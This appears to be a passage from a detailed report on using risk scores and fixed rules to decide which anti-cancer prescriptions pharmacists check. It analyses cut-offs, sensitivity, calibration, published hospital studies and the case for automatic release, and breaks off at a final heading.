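Fixed rules should carry over to SACT more easily than trained models. Treatment protocols already state doses, intervals and blood limits precisely, so there is more for rules to check against in SACT than in most of medicine. A trained model would need inputs that the general models lack, such as the cycle number, the time since the last cycle, the cumulative dose, and the difference between today's kidney function and the value used to calculate the dose.

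A model would also need enough examples for each drug and type of problem. A hospital that writes 30,000 cancer prescriptions a year, with problems in 3% of them, would collect about 900 labelled problems a year. The Seoul training data had 812 problems involving eight drugs, whereas these 900 would be spread over dozens of drugs and all 24 of the French tool's problem types. Cetuximab prescribed for a patient with a RAS mutation, for example, might turn up once or twice a year. The Kyushu study modelled only drugs with more than 1,000 prescriptions over six years, and many cancer drugs would not reach that number in a single hospital.

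Hospitals could pool their records. ONCOPHARM-IP is now part of CHIMIO, prescribing software that its manufacturer says more than 90% of French hospitals use. Pooling would provide more examples of rare problems, but it would also combine records from hospitals with different habits, since some query every borderline blood result and others don't. Developers would also benefit from collecting these records while pharmacists still check everything, because once pharmacists stop checking low-scored prescriptions, those prescriptions no longer produce labels.

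## Where to set the cut-off, and which errors fall below it

Raising the cut-off sends fewer prescriptions to a pharmacist, which saves time but leaves more errors in the low-risk group. Existing systems flag widely different shares of prescriptions. In the trial that Nagata and colleagues describe, MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, while the Seoul system flagged between 19% and 32% of anticoagulant prescriptions. Jeong and colleagues also mention MedGuard, which flagged 2.36% of prescriptions in a study that did not assess how many high-risk ones it missed.

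### An imaginary year

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a cancer service writes 50,000 SACT prescriptions a year and 500 of them (1%) contain a serious error. That is close to the rate of significant errors in one of the counts of electronic cancer prescriptions described earlier. The software puts half the prescriptions in the low-risk group and has a sensitivity of 90%, so 450 of the errors are in the high-risk group and 50 are in the low-risk group. Suppose also that pharmacists catch 85% of the serious errors in the prescriptions they check. That figure is a guess, because hospital records leave out most of the errors that pharmacists miss.

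| Group | Prescriptions | Serious errors | Missed if pharmacists check everything | Missed if nobody checks the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 25,000 | 450 (1.8%) | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Low-risk | 25,000 | 50 (0.2%) | 7.5 | 50 |
| Both | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 75 | 117.5 |

Releasing the low-risk group unchecked raises the number of missed errors from 75 to about 118, but pharmacists do 25,000 fewer checks. A normal check took 4 minutes 14 seconds in the Japanese hospitals, so this saves about 1,760 hours, or roughly one pharmacist's working year.

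The supplier of this software could truthfully claim that 99.8% of low-risk prescriptions contain no serious error. This percentage, called the negative predictive value, is high largely because 99% of all the prescriptions were free of serious errors to begin with. If the software sorted prescriptions by coin toss, the low-risk group would contain about 250 serious errors, and 99% of the group would still be free of them. If only 0.2% of prescriptions had serious errors, a coin toss would reach 99.8% too. Sensitivity is the better number to ask for because it shows what share of the serious errors the software has kept from the pharmacist.

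The same test can give very different lower confidence limits for sensitivity and negative predictive value. At its home hospital, the Seoul system flagged all 12 problem prescriptions, and the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval was 73.5% for sensitivity but 99.0% for negative predictive value. On a later day at another hospital, it flagged all four problem prescriptions, and the lower limit for sensitivity was 39.8%. When Jeong and colleagues pooled the 104 problems from their two larger outside tests, that limit rose to 96.5%. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends far more on the number of problems in the test than on the number of prescriptions.

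### The condition for doing no worse

Let d₀ be the share of serious errors that pharmacists catch when they check everything. Let s be the sensitivity of the score and d_H the share of errors that pharmacists catch in the high-risk group once the software has sorted the prescriptions. If nobody checks the low-risk group, the hospital catches s × d_H of all the errors. To do no worse than before, it needs

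s × d_H ≥ d₀

In the imaginary year, 0.90 × d_H must be at least 0.85, so d_H must rise from 85% to 94.4%. Pharmacists would have to catch 425 of the 450 errors in the high-risk group, including nearly two-thirds of those they used to miss.

If the sensitivity is lower than d₀, the hospital can't meet the condition, because even perfect checking of the high-risk group would not make up for the errors outside it. With a sensitivity of 95%, pharmacists would need to catch 89.5% of the errors in that group. The formula doesn't include the error rate or the size of the low-risk group, but the size still matters indirectly, because the time saved on the low-risk group is the main reason to expect pharmacists to do better on the rest.

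It is uncertain whether pharmacists would do better with fewer prescriptions to check. The hospital would have to use the saved hours for the remaining prescriptions rather than cut staff. If each remaining check could take twice as long, pharmacists would have ample time for the 19-item list that Ueki and colleagues tested, although that study did not show that the list helps them catch more serious errors. But the time saved would probably be less than half, because many low-risk prescriptions would be repeat cycles that are quick to check. However, errors are nearly twice as common in the high-risk group as in the whole year's prescriptions, which may help pharmacists stay alert.

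The calculation of 118 missed errors also assumes that pharmacists catch the same share of errors in both groups. They may catch a smaller share in the low-risk group, because software trained on their interventions tends to miss the same errors they do. If they would catch only 25 of the 50 errors in the low-risk group, they must catch 400 of the 450 in the high-risk group to reach 85% overall. Releasing the low-risk group would then lead to 100 missed errors instead of 118.

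That is less harmful, but it also makes the score look better than it is. A hospital that tests the score against its pharmacists' findings would know of 425 errors, 400 of them in the high-risk group, and would report a sensitivity of 94%, although the true figure is still 90%. Using 94% in the formula, the hospital would conclude that its pharmacists need to catch 90.3% of the errors in the high-risk group, when they need to catch 94.4%.

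The condition also assumes that pharmacists now check every prescription. A hospital with only enough staff to check half of them catches about 213 of the 500 errors if it picks that half at random, and about 383 if it uses the score to choose. So the same software could do a lot of good in a hospital that checks half of its prescriptions and some harm in one that checks them all.

### A test of low-scoring prescriptions

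Levivien, Cavagna and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning*, tested this kind of sorting at a French hospital that already used it daily. Corny and colleagues described the tool in 2020, and Corny is also the corresponding author of this evaluation, so the test was not independent.

The study was randomised and single-blinded. The randomisation must have concerned which prescriptions entered the sample, since the tool assigned the low and high scores. A clinical pharmacist reviewed 420 prescriptions, 107 with low scores and 313 with high ones, and the team used a multidisciplinary assessment to decide which problems could have had severe effects. At least one such problem occurred in 2.8% of the low-scoring prescriptions and 15.3% of the high-scoring ones. The reported p-value is 0.0248, but comparing the two percentages directly gives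 a value below 0.001, so the published one may come from a different comparison. Either way, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. During the study period, the tool excluded 55% of all the hospital's prescriptions from pharmacist review.

Prescriptions that are ruled out can still have problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Can a Hybrid Decision Support System Effectively Rule Out Prescriptions*, gives the rate of pharmacist interventions of any severity as 29% for low-scoring prescriptions, which would normally have skipped review, and 51% for high-scoring ones.

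Levivien and colleagues also report that their tool detected 94% of the severe problems, compared with 20% for ordinary decision support software. The 94% matches a simple count from the sample, where the percentages imply that 48 of the 51 prescriptions with a severe problem had high scores. But the sample contained about three high-scoring prescriptions for every low-scoring one, whereas most prescriptions in the hospital as a whole had low scores. Of every 1,000 prescriptions there, about 550 had low scores, and about 15 of these (2.8%) would have a severe problem, as would about 69 of the 450 with high scores. On these numbers, the sensitivity is 69 out of 84, or about 82%.

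The estimate is rough because it depends on three prescriptions. The true rate of severe problems in the low-scoring group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8%, which puts the sensitivity between about 60% and 95%. If the sensitivity is 82%, a hospital whose pharmacists check every prescription and catch 85% of severe problems would miss more of them if it used the tool to release prescriptions.

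The study is also far too small to rule out rare fatal errors. Even if none of the 107 low-scoring prescriptions had contained one, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.8%, or one in 36. In Lyon, Ranchon and colleagues found potentially fatal errors in at most about one in 800 cancer prescriptions. At that rate, a random batch of 107 has only about a 12% chance of including at least one, so a tool that couldn't separate fatal errors from the rest would probably have had none among its 107 low-scoring prescriptions.

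Neither abstract mentions cancer drugs. The study covered a general hospital's inpatients, and most SACT infusions follow a separate route with its own protocols and software. The researchers' conclusion that the tool improves safety also depends on most French hospitals not reviewing all their prescriptions. For such a hospital, 82% sensitivity is a large improvement on checking a random selection, but cancer services that verify every SACT prescription start from a much higher standard.

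### Errors that depend on missing information

The errors that fall below a cut-off are mostly the ones that look ordinary in the data the software uses. In the French hospital, the tool could not have detected two of the three severe problems in low-scoring prescriptions, because it lacked the information. For instance, its inputs did not include anti-Xa activity, a blood test that shows how strongly certain anticoagulants are working. It also could not read free text or tell that a doctor had left out one of the patient's usual medicines.

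The software would probably score the repeated 500 mg dose of carboplatin as low-risk if it used last month's creatinine. It would probably do the same for a paclitaxel dose that had not been adjusted for tingling fingers, if the symptom appeared only in a clinic letter. By contrast, a tenfold overdose is easy for software to flag, and a pharmacist would probably notice it too.

This affects how much a hospital can gain by running automated checks on the low-risk group. If a is the share of errors in that group that the automated checks catch, the condition becomes

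s × d_H + (1 − s) × a ≥ d₀

In the imaginary year, if pharmacists still catch 85% of the errors in the high-risk group, the automated checks must also catch 85% of those in the low-risk group. If pharmacists improve to 90%, they find 405 errors, so the automated checks need to find 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%. The same formula works for a lighter or later pharmacist check, as long as that check happens in time to stop the dose.

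However, a is the share that the checks catch among errors the score has already missed, which may be much lower than their success rate on errors in general. In the Seoul system, breaking any rule earns the maximum score, so every prescription below the cut-off has already passed all the rules, and running the rules again on the same data would catch nothing. A useful second check needs information that the score didn't use, such as a creatinine result that arrives after the software has scored the prescription.

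### Weighting errors by harm

So far every serious error has counted the same. If the hospital instead weights each error by its harm, the condition keeps the same form, but s becomes the high-risk group's share of total harm, and the three detection rates become shares of harm prevented.

Suppose 10 of the 500 errors could kill the patient, and the hospital gives each of these a weight of 50 and each of the others a weight of 1. The total weight is 500 + 490 = 990. If the low-risk group contains one potentially fatal error and 49 others, their weight is 99, and the weighted sensitivity is 90%, the same as before. If it contains five potentially fatal errors and 45 others, their weight is 295, and the weighted sensitivity falls to 70%. In both cases the low-risk group contains 50 errors, and 99.8% of its prescriptions have none. But in the second case pharmacists could not make up for the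 lower sensitivity even if they caught every error in the high-risk group.

A drawback of weighting errors is that catching enough extra minor ones, 50 with these weights, makes up for missing one more potentially fatal one. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can require the score to meet the condition separately for potentially fatal errors. That is a sensible rule, but ten such errors a year are too few to measure the sensitivity precisely.

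A hospital can also set the cut-off on harm-weighted scores. If pharmacists check any prescription with at least a 2% chance of an error of weight 1, then to be consistent they should check any with at least a 0.04% (one in 2,500) chance of an error of weight 50. A model trained on a few hundred labelled problems can't estimate such small chances reliably, so the hospital would have to keep checking every prescription for drugs where a plausible mistake could kill, whatever the score. These could be a large share of SACT prescriptions, which would leave fewer to release.

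### What a score of 2% means

Multiplying a score by harm only makes sense if the score is a real probability. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often problems occur. For example, about 2% of the prescriptions it gives a 2% chance of a problem should turn out to have one. A model can rank prescriptions well and still be badly calibrated. If its scores are all ten times too high, the order is still right, but a cut-off of 2% will send far too many prescriptions for checking.

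*Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores whole clinical trials rather than prescriptions. It uses information available before a trial starts, such as its design, number of sites and written description, to predict whether the trial will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. The team collected 42,112 finished trials from a public American registry. They counted a trial's error rate as unusually high if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 0.01%, and 4.62% of the trials met that definition.

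They then corrected the model's raw scores with Platt scaling, which converts each raw score f into 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)). They chose A and B to fit the outcomes in a set of trials reserved for this step, and tested the raw and corrected scores on 6,318 more recent trials.

| Predicted risk | Trials, raw scores | Share with a problem | Trials, corrected scores | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
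| Below 2% | 401 | 0% | 3,547 | 0.62% |
| 2% to 5% | 1,773 | 0.34% | 948 | 2.74% |
| 5% to 10% | 953 | 0.84% | 738 | 7.86% |
| 10% or more | 3,191 | 9.28% | 1,085 | 18.80% |

Fewer than 1% of the trials with a raw predicted risk of 5% to 10% had a problem. After the correction, the actual rate in each band fell within the predicted range. For the same model and trials, a cut-off of 2% would have ruled out 6% of the trials with the raw scores and 56% with the corrected scores.

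The correction made the predicted probabilities more accurate, but the model was no better at telling problem trials from others. A common measure of that ability is the AUC, the area under a different curve from the one in the carboplatin formula. It is the chance that a randomly chosen problem trial scores higher than a randomly chosen trial without a problem, and it was 0.862 both before and after. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a problem, 0 for none), fell from 0.090 to 0.041, and lower is better. Giving every trial the average risk of 4.91% would have scored about 0.047, so the raw probabilities were less accurate than that constant estimate and the corrected ones were only a little more accurate.

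The corrected figures also show that sensitivity falls as the cut-off rises. A cut-off of 2% misses 22 of the 310 problem trials, a sensitivity of 93%. Raising it to 5% rules out 71% of the trials but lowers the sensitivity to 85%, and at 10% the model rules out 83% with a sensitivity of only 66%. In the earlier review by Hêche and colleagues, models that detect medication errors typically had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.92, so a prescription score might have a roughly similar trade-off. But trials differ from prescriptions in almost every other way, and the labels depend on trial staff reporting dosing errors, which they don't always do.

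### Choosing the number

Many developers set the cut-off with a standard statistical formula. Johns, Guendouz and colleagues (2025) did so in *Using machine learning to predict pharmaceutical interventions*, which used 2,059,847 prescription lines from Strasbourg's university hospital. Each line is one drug on a patient's prescription, and 12.7% of the lines had led to a pharmacist intervention. The team compared two models built from decision trees, which flagged 46% and 53% of the lines that needed an intervention (their sensitivity). About half of those lines therefore fell below the cut-off. The team then looked for a better cut-off for one of the models using the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of problem-free lines left unflagged) minus 1.

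The resulting cut-off was 0.43, but the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an index of 0.67, while its reported sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 95% would give 0.93.

Even with correct figures, the Youden index is a poor way to choose a cut-off for releasing prescriptions, because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of specificity. In the imaginary year, one point of sensitivity is 5 serious errors, and one point of specificity is 495 correct prescriptions that pharmacists needn't check. The index would therefore accept one more serious error in the low-risk group to save 99 checks, or about seven hours of a pharmacist's time. Few hospitals would agree to that if asked directly. It would be better to start from the sensitivity that the condition requires, find the highest cut-off that achieves it, and then see whether the time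 saved is still worthwhile.

The Strasbourg model's scores are also higher than the real chance that an ordinary prescription line needs an intervention, because Johns and colleagues balanced the training data so that half of the lines had one. They did this to help the model learn from the less common class. If the model was well calibrated on the balanced data, a score at the cut-off of 0.43 corresponds to a real chance of about 10% in Strasbourg, and of less than 1% in a hospital where only 1% of lines need an intervention. None of the team's nine department-specific models covered oncology, so a cancer service would have to recalibrate such a model on its own prescriptions before choosing a cut-off.

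It would also need to check calibration for individual drugs. Suppose the 25,000 low-risk prescriptions in the imaginary year include 1,000 for carboplatin, and that 20 of these contain a serious error because the software has out-of-date creatinine results. The other 24,000 contain 30 errors. The error rate for the whole group is still 0.2%, as the model predicted, but the rate for carboplatin is 2%, which is higher than the average in the high-risk group.

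## Which checks can be automated

How a hospital can handle its low-risk prescriptions depends on how many of the pharmacist's checks software can carry out. Some checks are calculations or comparisons that a fixed rule can complete from structured data. For others, software can only rank prescriptions by how doubtful they look. The rest depend on clinical judgement or on facts missing from the record. Most items on the pharmacist's list involve all three kinds of check.

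| Check | A rule can settle | Software can only rank | A person has to find out or decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Whether the sum, units and cap are right | How unusual the dose is for such a patient | Why the prescriber reduced it |
| Interval and cumulative dose | Days since the last cycle, total of the doses on record | How likely it is that a cycle is missing from the record | Doses given at another hospital |
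| Blood results and organ function | Whether results are recent and within the protocol's limits | How likely the patient is to get worse | Whether to treat a patient just outside the limits |
| Interactions | Whether a listed pair of drugs is present | How much the pair matters for this patient | Medicines that nobody has recorded |
| Diagnosis | Whether the protocol lists this diagnosis | How closely a differently worded diagnosis matches | Whether an unlisted use is reasonable |
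| Side effects | Whether a recorded grade calls for a lower dose | How likely side effects are | What the patient says about them |

### When a rule is enough

An automated rule needs a definite limit, current data, and fields that mean what the rule's writer thinks they mean. The last condition is easy to overlook. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, describe a nasal spray dosing error that checking software missed at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray in each nostril. The prescribing system filled in a default dose of 2, meaning the adult dose of two sprays per nostril. The checking software treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which would be right for a child, and passed the prescription.

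The software flagged two to four wrong doses of this spray a month until April 2024, when pharmacists found a mismatch and changed the rule. In May it flagged 3,022, so it had presumably been missing thousands of overdoses in children before the change. In systemic anti-cancer therapy (SACT), a similar confusion between the dose for one day and the dose for a whole cycle could kill a patient.

### When software can only rank

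Whether a drug suits the diagnosis is hard to check with a fixed rule, because doctors word the same diagnosis in many ways. *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a general hospital in Chongqing handles this. The hospital's software gives each pairing of a diagnosis and a drug a weight for how well they match, and sends weak matches to a pharmacist. The pharmacist can't tell from the weight alone whether a weak match is a mistake, an odd phrase or a legitimate unusual use.

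The Shanghai hospital had a lot of trouble checking whether drugs fit the diagnosis. A third of its flagged prescriptions were for drugs that didn't seem to fit, and doctors went ahead with 98% of those prescriptions. The hospital had set these alerts to a level that doctors could ignore.

*Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data* (Balestra, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only the prescriber's behaviour and other context, without the patient's medical record. Such a score could help a pharmacist decide which order to open first, but it couldn't confirm that the dose is right.

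### When the record lacks the answer

Between March and July 2024, specialist pharmacists at a Dublin hospital used a new checking tool to verify 53 prescriptions for oral cancer drugs. They found 65 issues in 39 of the prescriptions (74%). That rate is far above the rates for injectable drugs, but the sample is small, and 19 of the issues concerned dispensing. Another 19 concerned the choice of dose.

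The pharmacists could not complete the verification of 12 prescriptions (23%), most commonly because of a dose reduction that nobody could explain (six cases). A rule can easily detect that a dose is below the protocol's, but not whether the prescriber lowered it because of side effects, carried over an old reduction that no longer applies, or made a mistake. The pharmacists tried to resolve issues by contacting specialist nurses (14 of 45 actions), reading patients' records (10) and reading clinic letters (8). A language model could do some of that reading, but it can't find reasons that are missing from the documents.

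Better recording would let software rules handle some of this work. *From Paper to Digital* (Booth, Dib and colleagues, 2026) describes standard templates introduced at a Melbourne cancer centre for pharmacists' checks on 112 oral cancer drugs. Between April and June 2026, pharmacists completed them for 193 of 195 new prescriptions. Thirty-eight patients (20%) started on a modified dose, and their templates all gave a reason, most often poor general fitness or poor organ function. If the hospital stored these reasons as codes, software could use them at later treatment cycles.

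At the first cycle, a pharmacist still had to record the reason. A rule that referred every modified starting dose to a pharmacist would also have flagged a fifth of these prescriptions, all of which had a documented justification.

### Five degrees of automation

A hospital can hand over more or less of the work. In order of increasing automation, the main options are:

| Degree | What changes | Who checks a low-risk prescription before preparation |
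|---|---|---|
| Reordering the queue | Pharmacists start with the highest scores | A pharmacist, in full, but later |
| Showing the score | The pharmacist sees the score or its reasons | A pharmacist, in full, but knowing the score |
| Shorter check | Software does the checks that rules can settle | A pharmacist, for the remaining items |
| Trained non-pharmacist staff | A technician follows a set list | A technician, who refers doubts to a pharmacist |
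| Automatic release | The prescription goes straight to preparation | Nobody |

Reordering the queue keeps full oversight only if pharmacists reach the end of it. They have a deadline, because the pharmacy has to make up the SACT infusion before the patient's appointment. If pharmacists run out of time, they will have to rush the checks on low-scoring prescriptions or delay those patients' treatment.

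Showing the score gives the pharmacist a hint about where to look. *Optimizing Clinical Monitoring Tools to Enhance Patient Review by Pharmacists* describes a real-time scoring system of this general kind for inpatients at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The pharmacist still does the whole check, but the hint may also influence their judgment, as it did for the Montreal pharmacists who changed their ratings after seeing a network's output.

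Dividing the work by task instead of by prescription can shorten each check. Software does the sums and compares the blood counts with the limits, and the pharmacist looks into side effects, unexplained dose changes and missing medicines. In the imaginary year described earlier, halving the time for every check would save as many hours as releasing half the prescriptions unchecked, and a pharmacist would still look at all of them. Automating the sums may not save that much, because most SACT systems already calculate the doses and the slow part may well be finding out why something looks odd.

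If trained non-pharmacist staff check the low-risk prescriptions, a person still looks at each one and can notice a missing result or ask a nurse about the patient. The Scottish guidance already allows trained pharmacy technicians to carry out clinical verification, but it is unclear how well they would check the low-risk group. In the study that compared oncology pharmacists with other pharmacists, the oncology pharmacists intervened more often, so training probably affects what a checker finds.

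Once a prescription is released automatically, the remaining safeguards before treatment are the prescriber's own review, the software's rules and the nurse's assessment at the bedside. The hospital can audit a sample of prescriptions to learn how often errors get through, but an audit done after treatment can't protect the patients in that sample.

### What real systems do with unflagged prescriptions

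Suppliers and hospitals often use the same phrases, such as "support for pharmacists", for quite different arrangements. A better way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens to a prescription when the software finds nothing wrong. The systems below handle general prescribing, and none has any published results for SACT.

**MedVerify** checks inpatient orders for wrong doses, contraindications and interactions. Singapore's National University Health System, a group of public hospitals and clinics, announced the tool in July 2026. In one case it flagged an order for metoclopramide and olanzapine, which together can cause movement disorders. Doctors also use both drugs to treat nausea and vomiting from chemotherapy, so a cancer ward could see this alert often.

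According to NUHS (2026), the tool's outputs are recommendations and pharmacists keep the final decision. This suggests that someone would still look at an unflagged order, but it is unclear whether they would check it fully or only glance at it. The tool is also not yet in routine use. GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare cluster built four pharmacy AI tools in nine months* reports that all four tools were still proofs of concept at launch, and that only MedTriage, which picks out patients who need counselling, had secured funding.

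In a follow-up article in August, NUHS (2026) reported that MedVerify was about 95% accurate in early testing and that the group aimed to introduce the tools from the end of 2027. Accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it combines missed problems with false alarms. For example, if 3% of orders contain a problem, software that never flags anything is 97% accurate.

Pharmacists across the group review almost 6,600 orders a day, which takes about 310 hours a week, or roughly 24 seconds per order. NUHS forecasts that the four tools together will save up to 850 hours a week and up to 2 million Singapore dollars a year. But 850 hours is all the time that pharmacists now spend on the tasks concerned: 350 on comparing medication lists, 190 on routine triage and counselling, and 310 on verification. To save all of it, they would have to stop doing these tasks, which is hard to reconcile with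 pharmacists making the final decision on every order.

NHS Ayrshire & Arran in Scotland scores patients instead of prescriptions. It began doing so after an incident in 2010, when a patient whom no pharmacist had reviewed came to harm that a pharmacist might have prevented (Morrison, 2014, *Improving patient safety by changing a clinical pharmacy service*). Twice a day, software calculates each patient's score from factors such as age, the number of medicines and particular drugs, and classes the patient as red, amber or green. Pharmacists see every new patient and every red one, then as many amber ones as they have time for. Green patients who are not new get no routine review.

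An evaluation found that pharmacists intervened sooner after a drug was prescribed, especially for high-risk medicines. The team also reported that the patients the software rated high-risk matched those pharmacists picked on a traditional ward round, but Morrison gives no figures for the match and no count of problems among patients rated green. At the time, the score used no laboratory results, so it would have missed a fall in kidney function. The score replaced a service in which some of the health board's wards had no regular pharmacist. A cancer service that already checks every prescription would risk losing more checks by relying on such a score.

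Such tools have since become common in Britain. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Using pharmaceutical prioritisation tools to improve patient care* cites surveys in which more than half of acute hospital organisations had used some form of prioritisation, but notes a lack of high-quality evidence that the tools work. In one of its examples, a team drops "age over 70" from the criteria on wards for older people, because nearly every patient there would qualify. A cancer service would have the same problem with a criterion such as "takes a high-risk drug".

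*Development and Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support System to Enhance Efficiency* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3,200-bed hospital in Hangzhou where the software blocks the most serious errors and lets doctors override lesser alerts by choosing a reason. After nurses have executed the orders, pharmacists can review them on a screen where a red light marks those the software has classified as inappropriate.

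Pharmacists can also open unmarked orders, but not many. The hospital wrote 5.8 million orders in a year, or about 15,900 a day, and had four review pharmacists on duty, so each would have nearly 4,000 orders a day to review. Only 2.3% of orders triggered an alert, which reduces that to about 90. Timing would also be a problem for SACT, because a review after the order has gone ahead may be too late for an infusion, even though it can still correct later doses of a tablet.

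After the hospital set up the review centre and refined its rules, the share of orders with alerts fell from 2.52% to 2.30%. Better prescribing or less sensitive rules could explain the drop. Pharmacists intervened for 2.2% of patients both before and after. Lin and colleagues had no data on harm.

Under direct signing in Chongqing, the doctor signs the prescription without prior pharmacist review if the software finds no problem. If it finds one, the doctor can change the prescription or send it to a pharmacist with a reason. Gui and colleagues report that the share of acceptable prescriptions rose from 92.5% to 96.4% with the software, and to 99.94% with the software and pharmacists together. They acknowledge that the software misses some problems and sometimes receives patient data late.

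At the eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, unflagged prescriptions and many flagged ones go straight to pricing and dispensing. For the lowest level of alert, the doctor sees a reminder and can carry on. For the middle level, the doctor must change the prescription or give a reason. If a pharmacist is online, the reason goes to them, and they have 30 seconds to respond before the software issues the prescription anyway. Even if the pharmacist objects, the doctor can usually overrule the objection by writing another reason.

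In 2024, the software flagged 123,914 (4.8%) of about 2.56 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions. Only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions reached a pharmacist, and the 30-second time limit ran out in 295 of those cases. Pharmacists therefore made 1,089 decisions, about one for every 2,350 prescriptions.

Tang and colleagues calculate that the share of acceptable prescriptions rose from 95.2% to 96.8% once they excluded those the system had stopped. This calculation counts every unflagged prescription as acceptable, including the children's overdoses from before the rule change. The Chongqing figures may have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues say they could not measure how many problems the software missed.

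Radiation oncology was the department closest to cancer drugs, and the system stopped only 46 of 2,685 flagged prescriptions there (1.7%). The hospital had downgraded that department's alerts to reminders. This may have been sensible if most of them were false alarms, but it also meant that a correct alert would have done little to stop a prescription.

### The argument for skipping routine orders

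The Chinese hospitals release orders automatically but have not measured what this misses. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues (2024) tested the idea at Mayo Clinic without releasing any orders, as described in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*. They build on an argument that A. J. Flynn made in 2009. Hospital pharmacists approve nearly every order before the patient gets the drug, including simple, standardised and low-risk ones, which takes time they could spend on patients who need more help. If rules can make the same check reliably, the pharmacist's approval of those orders is not worth the time it takes.

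The team chose ten of the 20 drugs that its pharmacists verified most often, such as paracetamol, laxatives and potassium chloride. None treats cancer, though ondansetron prevents sickness from chemotherapy. Pharmacists wrote rules for each drug covering dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates and interactions. For several days in April 2022, the rules ran in the background while pharmacists, who could not see the results, verified orders as usual.

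| | Passed the rules | Failed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved the order | 7,388 | 5,745 |
| Someone changed or stopped the order | 105 | 166 |

The rules would have released 7,493 of the 13,404 orders (56%). Pharmacists had approved 98.6% of these unchanged, only slightly more than the 98.0% of all orders. The rules flagged 166 of the 271 orders that somebody changed or stopped, so their sensitivity, in the sense used here, was 61%.

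The case for automation rests on the other 105 changes, none of which suggested a significant safety problem to the team. Fifty-one concerned timing, such as giving a stomach drug before meals. In 19 cases, there were two copies of the same order, and the rules rejected one while the pharmacist rejected the other. Others concerned the drug's form or which cabinet should supply it. At most 12 of the orders involved a change of dose or a laboratory result.

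The gain was also modest. The median check took 10 seconds, and a quarter took 4 seconds or less. Ojha and colleagues estimate that releasing the orders would free 28.7 hours a week across all of Mayo Clinic's hospitals, less than one full-time pharmacist's hours. That amounts to 10 seconds for each of about 10,300 orders a week. The true saving could be higher, since some checks took much longer than the median, but the estimate leaves out the time needed to maintain the rules.

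The trade-off changes with the drug's risk. For senna with docusate, a laxative, the rules passed 83% of the orders that pharmacists approved, but also five of the six that someone changed. For potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose, the rules caught 30 of the 31 changed orders but passed only 29% of the approved ones. Strict rules can be safe for a dangerous drug, but they release far fewer orders.

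### Does it extend to cancer drugs?

SACT meets one of Flynn's conditions well because treatment protocols make it highly standardised. Automation could also save much more time per prescription than at Mayo Clinic, since a normal check in the Japanese hospitals took about 25 times as long. But those checks probably take longer partly because the prescriptions need more thought.

SACT meets the low-risk condition much less well. In six of the orders that passed the Mayo rules, someone lowered paracetamol from 1,000 mg to 650 mg. The original dose was 54% higher than the new one, but both were acceptable. The carboplatin error described earlier is an excess of only 43%, yet it could leave a patient dangerously short of blood cells. The missed changes would also be different. Few of those at Mayo Clinic concerned the dose, whereas more than half of the pharmacists' interventions on cancer drugs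 in Grenoble did. A sensitivity of 61% may be tolerable when most of the missed changes concern mealtimes, but it would not be tolerable for SACT.

Supporters of automatic release could reply that they would start with the fourth cycle of a familiar regimen at an unchanged dose, not with first cycles or complicated regimens. This is the most attractive case for automatic release because the team has already settled the diagnosis and protocol, and the software can compare the new prescription with the previous one.

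An unchanged prescription may still be wrong because the patient has changed. Nerve damage from paclitaxel builds up over repeated cycles, and the patient may also lose weight, lose kidney function or be given a new medicine by another doctor. The oncology pharmacists mentioned earlier intervened more often for patients who had already had their drug than for those new to it. In that setting, automating repeat cycles first would have removed the pharmacist's check from the patients who needed it more often.

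A stricter rule could meet part of this objection. It would release a repeat cycle only if all of these were true:

- the dose and regimen match the last cycle, and the interval is correct
- the weight and blood results date from the current cycle and are within limits
- kidney and liver function have changed little since the last dose calculation
- a nurse or doctor has recorded a grade for each expected side effect, and none calls for a change
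- someone has confirmed the list of other medicines since the last cycle

A prescription with any item missing would go to a pharmacist. The rule would catch many changes in the patient, but it depends on staff asking the questions and entering the answers correctly. It might also release few prescriptions, as the rules for potassium chloride did. The number of SACT prescriptions that would pass is unknown, but a hospital could measure it by running the rule silently, as the Mayo team did.

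The argument applies more easily to the supportive drugs on a SACT prescription, such as ondansetron, but the Mayo rules still missed eight of the 29 ondansetron orders that someone changed or stopped. Releasing only the supportive drugs would also save little time, because a pharmacist would still have the prescription open to check the cancer drug.

### The comparison with laboratory results

Many hospital laboratories already release routine blood results without a person reviewing each one. Software typically checks that the analyser reported no fault, its quality controls were in range, and the result is within set limits and has not changed implausibly since the patient's last test. Results that pass go to the doctor, and staff review the rest.

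This is a useful precedent for automatic release by fixed rules, but the laboratory has an easier task. It only has to decide whether a measurement is believable, and most of the information it needs is in its own system. If a result looks doubtful, staff can often repeat the test on the same sample, and a doctor interprets the result before acting on it. A SACT rule has to determine whether a treatment is right for a patient, often without information it needs because nobody has entered it. An infusion also can't be taken back once it has been given.

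Pharmacies could still adopt the practice of comparing a new result with the last one. For systemic anti-cancer therapy (SACT), it would be useful to compare the patient's current kidney function with the value used to set the last dose. Comparing only the doses, as the Irish system does, would flag a dose that was correctly reduced because kidney function had fallen.

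## Making the safety case for automatic release

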